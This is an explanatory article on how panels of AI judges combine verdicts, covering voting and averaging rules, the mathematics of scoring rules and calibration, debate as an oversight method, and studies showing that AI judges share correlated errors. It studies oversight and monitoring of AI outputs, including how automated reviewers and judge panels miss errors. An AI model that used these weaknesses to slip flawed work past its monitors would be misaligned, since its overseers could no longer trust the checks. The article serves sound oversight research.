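# Should panels of AI judges average their verdicts or preserve disagreement?

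## What is a panel of AI judges, and what can be done with its verdicts?

A panel of AI judges is a group of AI models that assess the same piece of work, such as an answer to a question, a medical diagnosis or a change to a program's code. Each judge returns a verdict, which may be a label such as "correct", a score or a probability. A combining rule, such as the average or a majority vote, then turns the verdicts into one result. Developers use panels to test and train language models, and to decide whether a model's output is good enough to use.

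### Why AI models do the judging

Panels of AI judges belong to a field called scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check by themselves, often with the help of other AI systems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. By supervision they meant labels, reward signals or critiques, all of which an AI judge can supply. In their experiment, people answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

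The 2016 definition of the term, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, instead stressed making good use of limited human attention, which now looks like the tighter constraint. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that the volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's share was above 80% in May 2026, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way could have stopped about a third of the bugs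 behind past failures of its claude.ai service. That would have been useful, since good engineers had missed those bugs, but most of them would still have got through.

More effort alone does not make people reliable checkers either. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that participants grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

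An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. Depending on the prompt, it rates a single output, compares an output with a reference answer, or picks the better of two outputs. Earlier automatic measures were cruder. One common measure checks whether the reference answer appears word for word in the output, so it gave some models lower scores for writing dates in the British or Canadian style.

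### From one judge to several

By 2024 the usual judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It was expensive and tended to favour its own writing. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different companies instead, and later papers on panels usually start from theirs. They credit a 2023 multi-judge method for the idea, but they argued that a group of cheap judges could replace an expensive one.

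The panel had three members, which judged independently: Command R from Cohere, where the researchers worked, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. When the judges marked answers right or wrong, the researchers took the majority verdict. When the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, the researchers took the mean, because three judges often produced no clear majority. They tested the panel on six datasets and compared most of its verdicts with those of human annotators, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. On a set of questions drawn from web searches, the panel reached 0.763 and GPT-4 reached 0.627. The panel's ranking of chatbots was also closer than GPT-4's to a ranking based on votes by the public. The panel cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4.

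Telling GPT-4 in its prompt not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, which removes most of the panel's lead over it. The panel led its own best member by even less, 0.014 on one question set and 0.004 on another, and on a third Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel.

Later work has qualified the claim further. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones, because they made the same mistakes on the same items. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) got much the same figure for right-or-wrong errors from 32 judges. Favouritism may also be less of a worry than it was, at least in some settings. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard,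 Mundia and colleagues (2026) had three models from rival companies score thousands of diagnoses, and found no sign that any favoured its own maker's models.

### Combining rules

Suppose three judges score a proposed code change from 0 to 1, and the change passes at 0.5 or above. Microsoft's *Grader*, the guide to a tool that sends an AI agent's work to several judges at once, lists four ways to combine such scores. The mean is the default. The median takes the middle score, so one extreme score has little effect on it. The minimum takes the lowest score, so any one judge can fail the change. A majority vote turns each score into a pass or a fail and takes the more common result. A weighted vote, which is not on Microsoft's list, gives some judges more weight than others, usually because they have been more accurate in the past.

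The table applies all five rules to three changes. The scores in the first row come from Microsoft's worked example; the other two rows are invented.

| Change | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean | Median | Minimum | Majority vote | Weighted vote (C counts three times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.73, pass | 0.8, pass | 0.6, pass | 3–0, pass | 5–0, pass |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.47, fail | 0.6, pass | 0.1, fail | 2–1, pass | 2–3, fail |
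| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.53, pass | 0.4, fail | 0.3, fail | 1–2, fail | 3–2, pass |

When the judges broadly agree, the choice of rule hardly matters. The majority vote accepts change 2 and rejects change 3, while the mean does the opposite. How strongly a judge objects affects the mean but not the majority vote, which counts C's 0.1 on change 2 the same as a 0.4. Which rule is better here depends on why C gave 0.1. C may have spotted a security hole that A and B missed, or it may have misread the file, and the three scores are not enough to tell which.

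With an odd number of judges, the median passes exactly when the majority vote does, though the median also keeps a score that the vote discards. With three judges, a weighted vote that never ties either matches an ordinary majority vote or lets one judge decide every outcome, as C does here. Weights can produce other rules only on a larger panel.

The choice of rule also has measurable effects on real items. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies AI judges that check claims against evidence that sometimes both supports and contradicts them. It reports that a three-judge majority recognised such conflicts 77% of the time. Declaring a conflict whenever any judge saw one raised this to 89%, but lowered accuracy on claims with a clear answer from 78% to 67%. In almost half of the cases where the majority missed a conflict, one judge had seen it but was outvoted.

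How a tool handles missing verdicts can matter as much as its rule for combining them. If two of three judges crash, Microsoft's tool drops them and reports the remaining judge's score as the panel's. Under the default rule in the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading*, the institute's software assigns a grade only if more than half of the full panel votes for it. Missing votes do not lower that threshold, and an item without such a majority stays unscored.

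### What "preserving disagreement" can mean

People who want a panel to preserve disagreement may have different goals, and much of the argument about averaging comes from treating these goals as the same.

A panel can use a blind round, in which no judge sees another's verdict before giving its own. The 2024 panel worked this way, and so do the Microsoft and UK AISI tools. A blind round keeps the judges from influencing one another, which preserves any initial disagreement between them, however the verdicts are used afterwards.

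They may instead want the result to show how far apart the judges were. In the worked example above, Microsoft reports a mean of 0.73 and a "disagreement" of 0.2, which matches the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The mean alone doesn't show this gap. Change 2 has a mean of 0.47 and a gap of 0.6, but scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 would give the same mean with a gap of only 0.1. A reader would probably want to treat the two cases differently. For labels, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the share of pairs of judges that agree. In a panel of three, this is 1 when all agree, one third after a 2–1 split, and 0 when all three differ. *Panel of LLM Judges*, a software tool from the American health company CVS Health, returns every judge's score along with the mean, median, minimum and maximum.

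The mean alone is a poor substitute for any of these. Rouillard and colleagues left their panel's mean scores unrounded to reflect uncertainty from disagreement among the judges. An unrounded mean reflects that disagreement only partly, because on a scale of 1 to 5, a mean of 3 can come from three judges who all said 3 or from scores of 1, 3 and 5.

Or they may want a dissent to change what happens next. The bluntest way is a veto. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studied juries that accept AI-written database queries only when every judge agrees, which is the minimum rule applied to yes-or-no verdicts. A milder way is escalation, which means sending the item to a person, a stronger model or an independent test instead of accepting the panel's result. A split vote is an obvious trigger, but there are others. Rouillard and colleagues used low safety scores to choose hospital cases for expert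 review. *JuryProbe* (2026) escalates even some verdicts that the judges agree on. When a panel accepts a factual claim without consulting evidence, and its judges seem prone to the same errors, the method sends the claim to be checked against sources.

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) objects that the 2024 design suppresses disagreement between judges when it could use it as a signal. This is a fair objection to a system that keeps only the pooled score, but a weaker one to averaging itself, because a panel can average and still do all of the above. For example, it could collect its verdicts blind, report a mean of 0.47 with a gap of 0.6, and send every change with a gap above 0.5 to a human reviewer, while keeping the mean as the official score.

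### Two things called debate

In some panels, the judges deliberate, which means they see one another's verdicts or reasons and may revise their own. The literature often calls this multi-agent debate, a confusing name because "debate" also refers to a quite different oversight method. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates the two by purpose. In multi-agent debate, models exchange and revise answers to improve their joint output, while in the oversight method, a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers that it may be unable to check unaided.

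*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual form of deliberation. Each model answers the question and gives its reasons. In each later round, it reads the others' responses from the previous round and answers again. The majority answer after the last round is final. ChatEval, a 2023 system, applies the idea to judging by having AI evaluators discuss another model's answer before they grade it.

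Adversarial debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A separate judge, originally a human, then picks the winner, and the other agent loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, rather than compare every possible destination. The method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

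In deliberation, the judges both argue and vote. They can change their minds without penalty, and agreement is a normal way for the exchange to end. In a debate, the debaters argue but a separate judge decides, and a debater that abandons its answer partway through loses. That judge can itself be a panel, so a single system may use both debate and deliberation.

### What the verdict is for

The same verdict can serve three purposes, and a mistake does different damage in each.

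Some verdicts are used to measure a model's performance. Anthropic, for instance, has a Claude judge decide whether coding sessions succeeded, and reports a success rate of 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. An error on one session hardly affects that rate, but a bias shared by all the verdicts does. Other verdicts are used to train a model. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, uses feedback from an AI system guided by written principles; *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes those principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. A model in training adapts to whatever earns a good verdict, including the judge's mistakes. Verdicts are also used to decide whether to accept a particular output, such as a code change or a database query, and there a single wrong "yes" can let a bad output through.

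A theorem supports averaging for all of these purposes. Under many common scoring rules, the average of several forecasts scores at least as well as those forecasts do on average. But models of scientific communities show that a group that agrees too early can suffer lock-in, where it settles on a wrong answer and stops gathering the evidence that would have corrected it. How can averaging away disagreement be mathematically safe if losing disagreement is dangerous?

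## What exactly does averaging guarantee?

The theorem is about forecasts that are graded once the truth is known. Suppose a judge gives a probability p that a claim is true. A scoring rule is a formula that grades this forecast against the truth. Here the grade is a loss, so lower is better. Under the Brier rule, the loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the truth, which is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the actual outcome. A judge that gave the truth 1% has a loss of 4.6, and one that gave it 0% has an infinite loss.

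When the truth is held fixed, both losses are convex functions of the forecast, which means that a straight line between any two points on the loss curve never runs below the curve. For any convex loss, the loss of the average forecast is no greater than the average loss of the individual forecasts.

To prove this, let m be the mean of the judges' forecasts. Because the loss curve L is convex, some straight line touches it at m and never rises above it. If that line has slope s, each judge's loss L(pᵢ) is at least L(m) + s(pᵢ − m). The differences pᵢ − m average to zero because m is the mean, so the judges' average loss is at least L(m). This is Jensen's inequality. Mattei and Garreau (2023) draw two consequences in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*: the average forecast does at least as well as a randomly picked judge would do on average, and it never does worse than the worst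 judge.

The argument holds whatever the judges are like, even if they are copies of one another, biased, or bad at the task. It also holds for each item separately, whatever the true answer is, and therefore for any collection of items.

Manski (2010), in *When consensus choice dominates individualism*, applies the same inequality to decisions. Farmers with equal farms must choose in spring how heavily to plant, before anyone knows the harvest price, and extra planting brings diminishing returns. If they all plant the average of what each would have chosen, their mean profit is at least as high as if each had followed their own plan. This is true at every possible price, however poor their reasons were. Each farmer would still rather follow their own plan, because they believe it is best. Averaging is therefore good for whoever owns all the farms or runs the panel, but a judge confident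 in its own 0.9 has no reason to prefer the average.

### The average against its members

Three judges assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to a claim that turns out to be true. Their Brier losses are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22. Their mean forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.16. This is lower than the judges' average loss, as the theorem requires, but sixteen times the first judge's loss.

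The average does not always beat its best member, though it is often said to. On a single yes-or-no claim it cannot, because the mean lies between the highest and lowest forecasts, and one of those two is the nearest to the truth. Over many claims it sometimes can, if different judges are best on different claims. Suppose two claims are both true, and one judge gives them 0.9 and 0.5 while another gives 0.5 and 0.9. Each judge has a mean loss of 0.13, but the average forecast is 0.7 both times, for a loss of 0.09. If the same judge is best nearly every time, mixing in the others mostly makes the forecasts worse than that judge's own. Kohli's result, in which the best of nine judges roughly matched or beat the whole panel, is therefore compatible with the theorem. Mattei and Garreau recommend unequal weights when some models are known to be much better than others, though somebody then has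 to learn the weights.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a bigger panel is better. Without the judge at 0.3, the example's average rises to 0.75 and its loss falls from 0.16 to about 0.06. Without the judge at 0.9, the average falls to 0.45 and the loss rises to about 0.30. Without the middle judge, both stay the same. The average loss of these three smaller panels is 0.175, slightly more than the full panel's. Mattei and Garreau prove that, under any convex loss, dropping a judge at random does not help on average. Dropping the right judge does help, but nobody can be sure which judge that is before the truth is known.

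They also show that the expected loss falls or stays the same as a panel grows, provided that the judges are statistically interchangeable. A duplicate judge breaks that condition. If two judges have independent, unbiased errors of equal size, their average has half the expected squared error of either one. Adding a third judge that repeats the first raises this fraction to five ninths, because the first judge's errors now count double.

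### Disagreement as the source of the gain

In the worked example, averaging improved the loss from 0.22 to 0.16, a gain of 0.06. That number is also the variance of the forecasts: they lie 0.3, 0 and 0.3 away from their mean, and the squares of those distances average 0.06. The match is exact for every panel under squared error. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the identity for groups of neural networks that predict a number, and called the variance the ambiguity:

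loss of the average = average loss − variance of the forecasts

Each judge's error is the sum of two parts, the judge's distance from the panel's mean and the mean's distance from the truth. When we square this sum and average over the judges, the cross term disappears because the distances from the mean cancel, just as they did in the proof of Jensen's inequality. The gain from averaging is therefore the average squared distance from the mean, which doesn't depend on the truth. If the claim had been false, the three judges' squared errors would have been 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, or 0.42 on average, and the mean forecast's would have been 0.36, so the gain is again 0.06.

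So all of the gain comes from disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby observe that a million identical networks hold no more information than one, and write, "We want the networks to disagree!"

Suppose instead that the three judges confer first and all settle on 0.6. Each judge now has a loss of 0.16, and so does the average, so averaging gains nothing. Conferring did no harm here because the judges happened to settle on the mean of their original forecasts. If they had all moved to 0.3, the panel's loss would have been 0.49, and if they had all moved to 0.9, it would have been 0.01. Jensen's inequality holds with equality in each case, so an operator can't use it to determine whether conferring was a good idea. It applies to whatever forecasts are combined, regardless of how the judges arrived at them.

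A large gain is not a sign of a good panel either. Three judges that independently give 0.9 to a true claim gain nothing from averaging, yet they do far better than the mixed panel. More disagreement is desirable only if the members do not get worse in the process. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to approximate a simple function from 200 examples. To make the networks differ, they held back 40 examples from each, choosing the sets to overlap as little as possible. The group's error was no lower than when they held back nothing. In other set-ups, holding back examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. It looks as though the extra disagreement sometimes only offset the damage done by training on less data.

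Computing the judges' variance doesn't require knowing the truth, which makes it useful beyond averaging. Since the squared error of their average cannot be negative, the judges' average loss must be at least as large as their variance. So if judges disagree widely, some of them must be badly wrong. Close agreement doesn't show that they are right, though, because they can share the same error. In another experiment, Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose what their five networks learned next. From 800 random inputs, they picked the one on which the networks disagreed most and added its true value to the training data. The networks learned the function significantly better this way than from random examples.

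### Scores that break the guarantee

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects its best score when it reports what it believes. The Brier and logarithmic rules are both proper and convex, so the two properties are easy to confuse. The proof above uses only convexity, which is about how different forecasts score once the outcome is fixed, whereas propriety is about the different reports one forecaster could make while it is uncertain about the outcome.

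The spherical rule is proper, but its loss is not convex everywhere, so averaging can make the loss worse. If p is the probability that a judge gave to what happened, the loss is −p / √(p² + (1 − p)²), which runs from 0 at worst to −1 at best. Suppose two judges give 0 and 0.3 to the true outcome. Their losses are 0 and about −0.394, with a mean of about −0.197. Their average forecast, 0.15, has a loss of about −0.174, which is worse. Mattei and Garreau calculate that the loss is convex while a forecast gives the wrong answer less than about 64%, and concave beyond that. Both judges here gave the wrong answer at least 70%, so their average forecast was bound to have a worse loss than the mean of their losses. The spherical rule is unusual, though, because most of the strictly proper rules that people use for yes-or-no questions are convex.

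Plain accuracy is a much more common exception. It counts 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the loss jumps at a forecast of 0.5 instead of curving, and neither averaging nor majority voting has a guarantee. Suppose three judges give a true claim probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean, 0.57, is on the right side of 0.5, but the majority votes against the claim. If the judges give 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 instead, the majority is right and the mean, 0.43, is wrong.

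Majority votes still satisfy an exact identity, which *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) credits to Brown and Kuncheva. It resembles the ambiguity decomposition, except that the disagreement term can be added as well as subtracted. The majority's loss equals the judges' average loss minus the share of dissenters when the majority is right, and plus that share when it is wrong. In a 2–1 vote where the two are right, the average loss is one third, and subtracting one third gives 0. If the two are wrong, the average loss is two thirds, and adding one third gives 1. In that second case, the majority vote does worse than a judge picked at random, who would have a one in three chance of being right.

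The same thing happens over many items. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Mattei and Garreau saw both effects in one medical data set. They added neural networks one at a time to an ensemble that classified images of skin lesions as melanoma or a benign growth. The logarithmic loss fell steadily, even on the images that the full ensemble got wrong. Accuracy had no clear trend overall, but it rose on the images that the full ensemble got right and fell on the others.

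The theorem covers the probability a panel computes by averaging, but not the yes-or-no verdict it reaches by rounding that probability. In the earlier example, one judge accepted a true claim and two rejected it. If each vote is treated as a forecast of 1 or 0, the judges' Brier losses are 0, 1 and 1, or 0.67 on average. The share of votes in favour, one third, is an ordinary average of those forecasts, and its loss is 0.44, which is 0.22 lower than the judges' average loss. Rounding that share down to "reject" raises the loss to 1. This matters for a panel that decides whether to accept a code change, because it has to round at some point.

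The median has its own guarantee, which falls somewhere between the other two. Manski shows that when payoffs fall steadily on either side of the best choice, adopting the median leaves a majority of the group at least as well off as their own choices would have. In the example with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the median is 0.6. It matches the second judge either way, and it beats the third if the claim is true or the first if the claim is false. The guarantee does not depend on how much worse the median does than the remaining judge.

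### Matching the average to the score

Even where the plain average has its guarantee, another way of pooling may suit the score better. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, begin with a meteorologist whose three weather models give a 10%, a 25% and a 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The plain average is 35%. The best-known alternative uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The models' odds are 1 to 9, 1 to 3 and 7 to 3. Averaging the logarithms of these odds and converting the result back into a probability gives about 31%.

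Averaging log-odds gives a very confident judge more influence than a plain average does, because log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.98 to 0.99 is about as long as the step from 0.5 to 0.67. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.5 have a plain average of 0.745 but a log-odds average of 0.91. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the confidence is justified. A forecast of exactly 0 has log-odds of negative infinity, so it forces the result to 0 unless another judge forecasts 1, in which case the average is undefined. An operator would have to trim such forecasts first.

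Neyman and Roughgarden show that the choice between the plain average and the log-odds average follows from the scoring rule. Their method takes each judge's forecast p and calculates how much lower its loss would be if the claim were true than if it were false. It then averages these differences over the judges and finds the forecast whose difference equals that average. Under the Brier rule the difference is 2p − 1, which is linear in p, so the method gives the plain average. Under the logarithmic rule the difference is the log-odds of p, so the method gives the log-odds average.

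By construction, the pool's loss changes between "true" and "false" by the same amount as the judges' mean loss does. The gain over the judges is therefore identical whichever way the claim turns out. No other forecast can guarantee as much. One that did at least as well in both cases would be an equally good report for somebody who actually believed the pooled figure, and a strictly proper rule rules that out. Here are the three judges at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 again, this time under the logarithmic rule:

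| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss of the three judges | 0.607 | 1.192 |
| Loss of the plain average, 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| Loss of the log-odds average, 0.64 | 0.443 | 1.028 |

The plain average gains 0.096 if the claim is true and 0.276 if it is false. The log-odds average gains 0.164 either way. Both gain in either case, as Jensen's inequality guarantees, but the log-odds average has the larger minimum gain.

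Matching also resolves the spherical counterexample. The spherical rule's own pool combines forecasts of 0 and 0.3 into about 0.18, instead of their average of 0.15. The pooled forecast's loss is about −0.214, which is better than the judges' mean loss of −0.197.

Philosophers have argued over a similar case, in which two people who respect each other's judgement give the same claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and have to compromise. Splitting the difference gives 0.6. In *Scoring Rules and Epistemic Compromise* (2011), Sarah Moss proposed that they should choose the probability whose expected value, averaged over the two of them, is highest, with each person calculating expected value from their own beliefs and their own way of valuing accuracy. *Epistemic Value and Epistemic Compromise* (2013), a published reply to Moss, points out that under her proposal the compromise between x and y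 need not be (x + y)/2.

Moss's method and the plain average agree if both people use the same proper rule. The mean of their two expectations is what somebody who believed 0.6 would expect, and under a proper rule that person does best by reporting 0.6. The two methods differ when the two people value accuracy differently. If the person at 0.9 uses the logarithmic rule and the person at 0.3 uses the Brier rule, both as written above, the best compromise is about 0.73. This is because, at any given distance from one's own opinion, a further step away reduces expected accuracy more under the logarithmic rule.

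Moss's result is compatible with Neyman and Roughgarden's because the two methods run the comparison in opposite directions. Moss's compromise is the probability that the two people, going by their present beliefs, rate highest on average. Neyman and Roughgarden describe their pool as the probability that would make the experts least wrong if it were correct. If both people use the logarithmic rule, Moss's method gives 0.6 and Neyman and Roughgarden's gives 0.66. A panel of AI judges normally has one operator and one score, so Moss's problem seems most likely to come up when the same verdict has to serve users who disagree about which errors are serious.

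### Why the average is underconfident

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it rates 70% likely turn out to be true. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if two or more calibrated forecasts differ, any weighted average that gives each of them some weight is uncalibrated. The average is usually too close to the base rate, the probability that everyone would give without specific evidence.

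Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain this by what each forecaster knows. In one of their models, forecasters predict whether a borrower will default. Suppose two analysts share a prior of 50%, weighted as if they had already seen one default and one repayment. Each then sees two different past loans, both of which defaulted. Each analyst counts three defaults out of four and forecasts 0.75, so their average is also 0.75. Someone who had seen all four loans would count five defaults out of six and forecast 0.83. The average is lower because both forecasts include the prior, while each analyst's evidence is in only one forecast and so gets half weight.

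The Brier rule lets us calculate the size of the effect. A calibrated judge that gives a claim probability p should expect a loss of p(1 − p). Suppose a panel of calibrated judges has an average loss of 0.18 over many items, and the variance between their forecasts averages 0.06. Taken at face value, the panel's average forecasts imply an expected loss of 0.18 + 0.06, or 0.24. By the ambiguity decomposition, their actual loss is 0.18 − 0.06, or 0.12. The gap is twice the variance, so the disagreement that improves the average's score also makes the average underconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves the same relation for a family of scoring rules.

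*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, warns that seeking out diverse forecasts can help when predicting a number but can harm a pooled probability. The pooled probability still scores at least as well as its members do on average. But an operator who sends everything below 0.8 for review would be checking items pooled at 0.75 that the panel's combined evidence had already settled.

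The usual remedy is extremizing, or moving the average further from the base rate. Ranjan and Gneiting fit a curve to recalibrate the average. A simpler version multiplies the average's log-odds by some factor above 1, and in the loan example a factor just under 1.5 turns 0.75 into 0.83. Averaging log-odds without such a factor isn't enough, because two forecasts of 0.75 still average to 0.75. The direction of the adjustment depends on the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so Lichtendahl and colleagues count a forecast of 40% there as more extreme than one of 30%, although 40% is closer to a half. A method that always pushes away from a half would wrongly lower both forecasts.

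Extremizing can also go too far. If the judges are overconfident, it puts back some of the excess confidence that averaging removed. And if the two analysts had looked at the same two loans, neither would have had evidence to add, and 0.75 would have been the right answer. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information generally reduces the correction needed and can even reverse it, so that the best forecast is less extreme than the average. They add that statistical models often pick up the same features from their training data. An operator who wants to extremize a panel's average therefore has to know how much the judges' evidence overlaps. The forecasts for a single item aren't enough to determine this, because two judges can both give 0.75 whether or not they saw the same evidence.

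## How many independent opinions does a panel contain, and what can its disagreement reveal?

The hope that several judges will correct one another's mistakes goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right. If the voters err independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

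*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: voters are equally competent, are right more often than chance, vote independently, and each cast one vote between two options. AI panels often violate several of these, but independence matters most here because correlated errors can reduce or even reverse the majority's advantage.

Judges are independent if, once the right answer is fixed, one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. Good judges can meet this condition and still agree often, because they are often right. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that courtroom juries fail it because all the jurors see the same body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, extra jurors only make a wrong majority more likely. AI judges also read the same item, and they were trained on much of the same text. Condorcet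 concluded that bigger groups are better and that huge ones are nearly infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both conclusions as controversial. Some later theorems favour a small group instead.

### Counting effective votes

In a May 2026 study, Kohli measured how far a real panel of nine judges falls short of independence. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common one as the right answer.

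Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a list of ones and zeros and computed the correlation between the lists for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI, the mean correlation was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into effective votes, the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel of k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

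A panel of k judges has k effective votes if their mean correlation is 0 and one if it is 1. For Kohli's nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As k grows, the result approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, so adding more similar judges, however many, would gain less than half a vote. The first five judges already provided 1.96 effective votes on average.

The table compares the panel's majority verdict with its best member and with a simulation in which judges with the same error patterns voted independently. The simulation accounted for differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed.

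| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The panel's lead on MNLI is within the noise, and the panel trails its best member on the other two datasets. Identifying the best judge requires items with known answers, though, and the best judge differed between datasets: it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Weighting the judges by their accuracy recovered little of the shortfall.

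On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. In about half of the 51, judges labeled a contradiction where most people saw none.

Ambiguity can't explain much of the overlap in these errors. Some may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the right answer is only what most people chose, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the judges' sampling more random, and the number of effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. On RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7% of the time but had only 1.99 effective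 votes.

Using different companies' models didn't help much either. The correlation between judges averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes. Ten human labels per item had between 4.0 and 5.8, though Kohli estimated this by drawing labels from the pool of 100 rather than tracking the same ten people.

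### Newer judges

Newer judges do not appear to be more independent than Kohli's, which came out in 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested 32 judges on the same three datasets, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Their panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. Solving the formula for correlation gives means of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, all higher than in Kohli's panel. Some of the increase may come from the panel's make-up, because it included up to five models from one company.

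The count also depends on the panel's purpose. When people split 60–30–10 over three labels, an operator may want the panel to reproduce that split, and then it matters which wrong label a judge chose. Li and colleagues asked how many randomly drawn human labels would match the human distribution as closely as their 32 judges did. The answers were 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4, and extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised them only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

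Changing which judges were on the panel helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. In every case they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and whose errors were 25% to 56% more varied on another of their measures. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. They chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

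A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found only about 2.6 effective votes in 21 combinations of model and prompt, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), however, the median of several verdicts did not significantly beat the best single judge on any test set, even with stronger language models as judges. The study also examined 83 confident mistakes by Jev, a different type of judge, and found that the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

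Panels with similar counts can perform so differently partly because the formula uses only the correlations between pairs of judges. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair, so the formula gives three effective votes. If the third judge is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, the majority is wrong a quarter of the time. If the third judge is wrong exactly when one of the others is right and the other is wrong, the majority is wrong three quarters of the time.

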